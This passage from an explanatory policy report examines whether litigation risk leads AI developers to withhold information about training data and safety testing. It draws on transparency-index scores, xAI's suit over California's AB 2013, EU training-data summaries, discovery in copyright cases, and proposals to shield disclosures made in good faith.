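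Those researchers are unnamed, so their reason is known only secondhand. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* also describes the threat of litigation as a commonly cited reason for sharing less, but it came out of a meeting that EleutherAI helped to organise, so it adds little independent support. EleutherAI also has a stake in the question. Copyright notices forced its dataset, the Pile, offline, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the new dataset. Copyright holders can find their work more easily in published data than in data that a company trains on but doesn't release.

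A developer can safely disclose its training data if it has permission to use all of it. The Common Pile holds eight terabytes of open text from 30 sources. Kandpal and colleagues trained two small models on it, and both performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. Neither was trained on more than two trillion tokens (word fragments), while Alibaba's Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion, so the experiment doesn't show that open text is enough for a leading model.

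### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company disclosed enough. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers independently scored all the items and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

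The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The drop overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers kept only nine indicators as they were and made many others stricter. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies had used those reports to disclose information they had not published elsewhere, so fewer reports meant lower scores.

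The scores on individual topics are more useful for telling apart the causes of secrecy. The table shows the share of indicators each company satisfied.

| Developer | How it obtained its data | Size and make-up of the data | Computing power | Basic facts about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
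| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 38% |

Competition, or a general habit of secrecy, probably explains much of what the leading closed developers withhold. If fear of copyright suits were the main reason for withholding information, companies would hide their training data and be fairly open about the rest. But OpenAI also did not disclose the number of chips it trained on or the number of parameters in its model, which would be useful to a rival but of little use to an author suing the company.

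The legal explanation fits Meta better. Meta published the weights of the model in the index, so competitors could already study and use it, but it still disclosed little about the data. However, Alibaba and DeepSeek did much the same, even though American authors would find them harder to sue. Companies may want to keep a good dataset from rivals even when they are willing to share the model.

In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Authors first sued the company that June, but programmers had already sued it over a coding tool in November 2022. The statement is decent evidence that competition mattered, but it only weakly suggests that lawsuits didn't, because a company that fears lawsuits would be unwise to say so.

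Wan and colleagues accept that copyright litigation discourages companies from disclosing information about their data, but they conclude that companies' choices explain most of the variation in disclosure. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Those choices may depend on legal exposure. IBM sells to businesses, which want to know whether using a model could expose them to a copyright claim, and a company with cleaner data risks less by describing it.

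### xAI's suit against California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued the state's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

xAI objects mainly on grounds of competition. It calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that its datasets are valuable because they are not public, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It claims violations of the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the law, criticises xAI for claiming other people's data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This is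 only partly fair, because a company's selection from public material can be a secret even if every item in it is public. But that argument protects a detailed recipe better than it protects a high-level summary.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that this did not amount to a ruling that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

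Copyright owners would gain only a little if California won. According to Popular AI, an illustrator who suspects that xAI's Grok learned from a particular drawing might find the source of a dataset and the period when xAI collected it. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so the illustrator would still need discovery to prove the copying.

### Europe's training-data summaries

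The EU's AI Act is partly intended to help claimants. According to Pinsent Masons, its preamble states that the summaries of training data should help copyright holders and others "exercise and enforce their rights". A developer that writes a good summary therefore helps people who might sue it.

AIAL, short for AI Accountability Lab, grades these summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe. In March 2026 there was nothing to grade from OpenAI, Google or xAI, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported. By 7 August AIAL had found 39 summaries, graded 38 of them, and judged that 20 more were missing. Most got about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.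 Several gaps recurred:

- No developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the official template asks for them.
- Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, so nobody can check which pages it contained.
- Some, including Mistral, didn't identify their crawlers, which website owners need to know in order to block them.
- Many used vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" take certain steps to filter illegal content.

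AIAL also found that no summary mentioned a data source that was then the subject of a lawsuit. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary doesn't list the sites the company scraped. Companies that fear lawsuits would likely leave out such sources, but developers didn't name any other websites either, so the omission doesn't show that they were hiding the disputed ones in particular.

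AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab's newer count, listed 80 summaries found and 46 missing at the beginning of December. The number of summaries had doubled since August, but the share missing had hardly changed, at a little over a third. The highest grades went to developers that build on openly available data, such as the French start-up Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 got C and D+, so film studios probably can't learn much from its summary about which films the model was trained on.

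Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain all the grades. Authors have been suing Nvidia since 2024, yet its main family of models got a B for transparency. The lab couldn't find summaries for several recent IBM models, even though IBM came first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Some companies may have neglected the duty to publish a summary, or published one where the lab couldn't find it.

The template also allows companies to comply with parts of it while revealing little. Open Future criticises it for accepting broad ranges where precise figures would be more useful.

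Enforcement may change the incentives. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they included questions about copyright. Companies may now be fined for a vague summary, but because a precise one may bring claims from copyright owners, most will probably consider vagueness cheaper until the Commission fines somebody.

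### Lawyers and safety research

There is much less evidence that lawyers restrict safety research on AI models. Wan and colleagues observe that publishing a model's risks could increase a company's liability. Of the 13 companies they studied, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Good test scores help sell a model, so companies would favor publishing capability tests even without lawsuits. OpenAI, which now faces dozens of injury suits, was one of the four, although most of those suits came after the researchers collected their data.

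The clearest evidence concerns products other than AI models. In September 2025, former Meta researchers testified to the US Senate that the company's lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. Internal documents included advice to conduct sensitive studies under legal privilege. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety.

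The following month, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had tried to limit liability by advising researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers. She ruled that privilege did not protect the advice because of an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that anyone had destroyed findings.

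Meta also builds AI models, so its lawyers could give the same advice about those, but there is little comparable testimony about model testing. Safety researchers who have left OpenAI and other developers and publicly criticised them have complained mostly about haste and competing priorities. If lawyers were routinely stopping tests, more of these researchers would probably have said so, though companies could be concealing the practice well. Suits such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, which use short testing time as evidence, may yet lead lawyers to restrict testing more often.

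### What lawsuits have forced companies to reveal

Lawsuits also reveal facts that companies would not otherwise publish. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup's June 2025 ruling described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 the company hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, then bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

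According to the ruling, Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but kept its pirated copies. It began changing its methods before the authors sued, so EleutherAI's claim that lawsuits did not change how developers obtain data is too strong, at least if the claim also covers the fear of lawsuits. Anthropic took more care with new books but disclosed nothing about the old ones, and outsiders learned about both only through the case.

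*Kadrey v. Meta* produced the most direct evidence of a company revealing less to limit its legal exposure. In an internal email, a Meta product director proposed ways to reduce the risk of training on LibGen, a large pirate library, including removing files clearly marked as pirated and not disclosing that Meta had used LibGen. The claimants obtained the email through discovery, and it became evidence in the case.

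Meta also tried to keep material in the case confidential. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that one such request was "designed to avoid negative publicity" and would not protect business information from competitors. This episode is a good reason for courts to check whether companies that cite trade secrets, as xAI does, are sincere.

Discovery can reach users' records too. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. The order covered chats from most consumer accounts, including chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI's duty to keep new ones ended that September. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds but later had to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying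 details removed. Many of the users whose conversations were in the sample had nothing to do with the dispute.

A company can avoid some of this by keeping less from the start, but deleting data can raise awkward questions. In 2022 OpenAI deleted two datasets that authors say came from LibGen. It first said it deleted them because it had stopped using them, then argued that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion, and OpenAI said it would appeal. A company that gives an innocent reason for destroying evidence risks losing the right to keep its other reasons secret.

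But discovery is a poor substitute for publication. It happens only when somebody sues and the case lasts long enough, and the court often lets only the lawyers and their experts see the material. The *Times*'s lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. The public may learn nothing if the parties settle first, as they did in Megan Garcia's case. Discovery is also more useful to claimants who can already guess what they will find.

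### Protecting disclosure made in good faith

One remedy is to stop claimants from using certain disclosures in court. The US Congress did this in 1998, when companies feared that describing their preparations for the millennium computer bug would invite lawsuits. Under the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, claimants generally couldn't use such statements to prove that their contents were true, with exceptions for bad faith and fraud. A 2005 law gives similar protection to hospitals' reports on medical errors, but not to patients' ordinary medical records.

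Preventing claimants from using a company's safety studies in court might encourage more safety research, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a study costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a danger in a model. If the danger exists and the company doesn't look for it, claims will cost $40 million, or $4 million on average. If the study finds the danger, the company can prevent half of the harm, but the report proves that the company knew about the rest, which raises the remaining claims from $20 million to $50 million. The company's average cost is then $6 million with the study and $4 million without it, so it won't run the study. If claimants couldn't use the report, the average cost with the study would fall to $3 million, and the study would be worthwhile.

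With this protection, the people still harmed would recover $20 million instead of $50 million. Companies might also label every damaging document a safety study. A reasonable limit, modeled on the hospital law, would protect the analysis but leave the underlying facts, such as users' conversations and the dates of tests, open to discovery. A company that found a serious danger and did nothing should probably lose the protection.

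The same remedy makes little sense for training data. Copyright owners want the information largely to enforce their rights, and a disclosure they couldn't use in court would defeat that purpose. It would be better to put developers who withhold the information at a legal disadvantage. The TRAIN Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer used their work demand its training records. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

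Developers could also report in confidence to a regulator, as they now do when they answer the AI Office. This protects trade secrets and lets the regulator check the answers, but a copyright owner learns nothing directly. Outside researchers need a different kind of protection, because a developer might sue them or close their accounts for probing its model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a point to companies that disclose their policy on legal action against researchers who test models in good faith. A binding promise not to sue would let outsiders find and publish dangers that the company's own lawyers might prefer not to put in writing.
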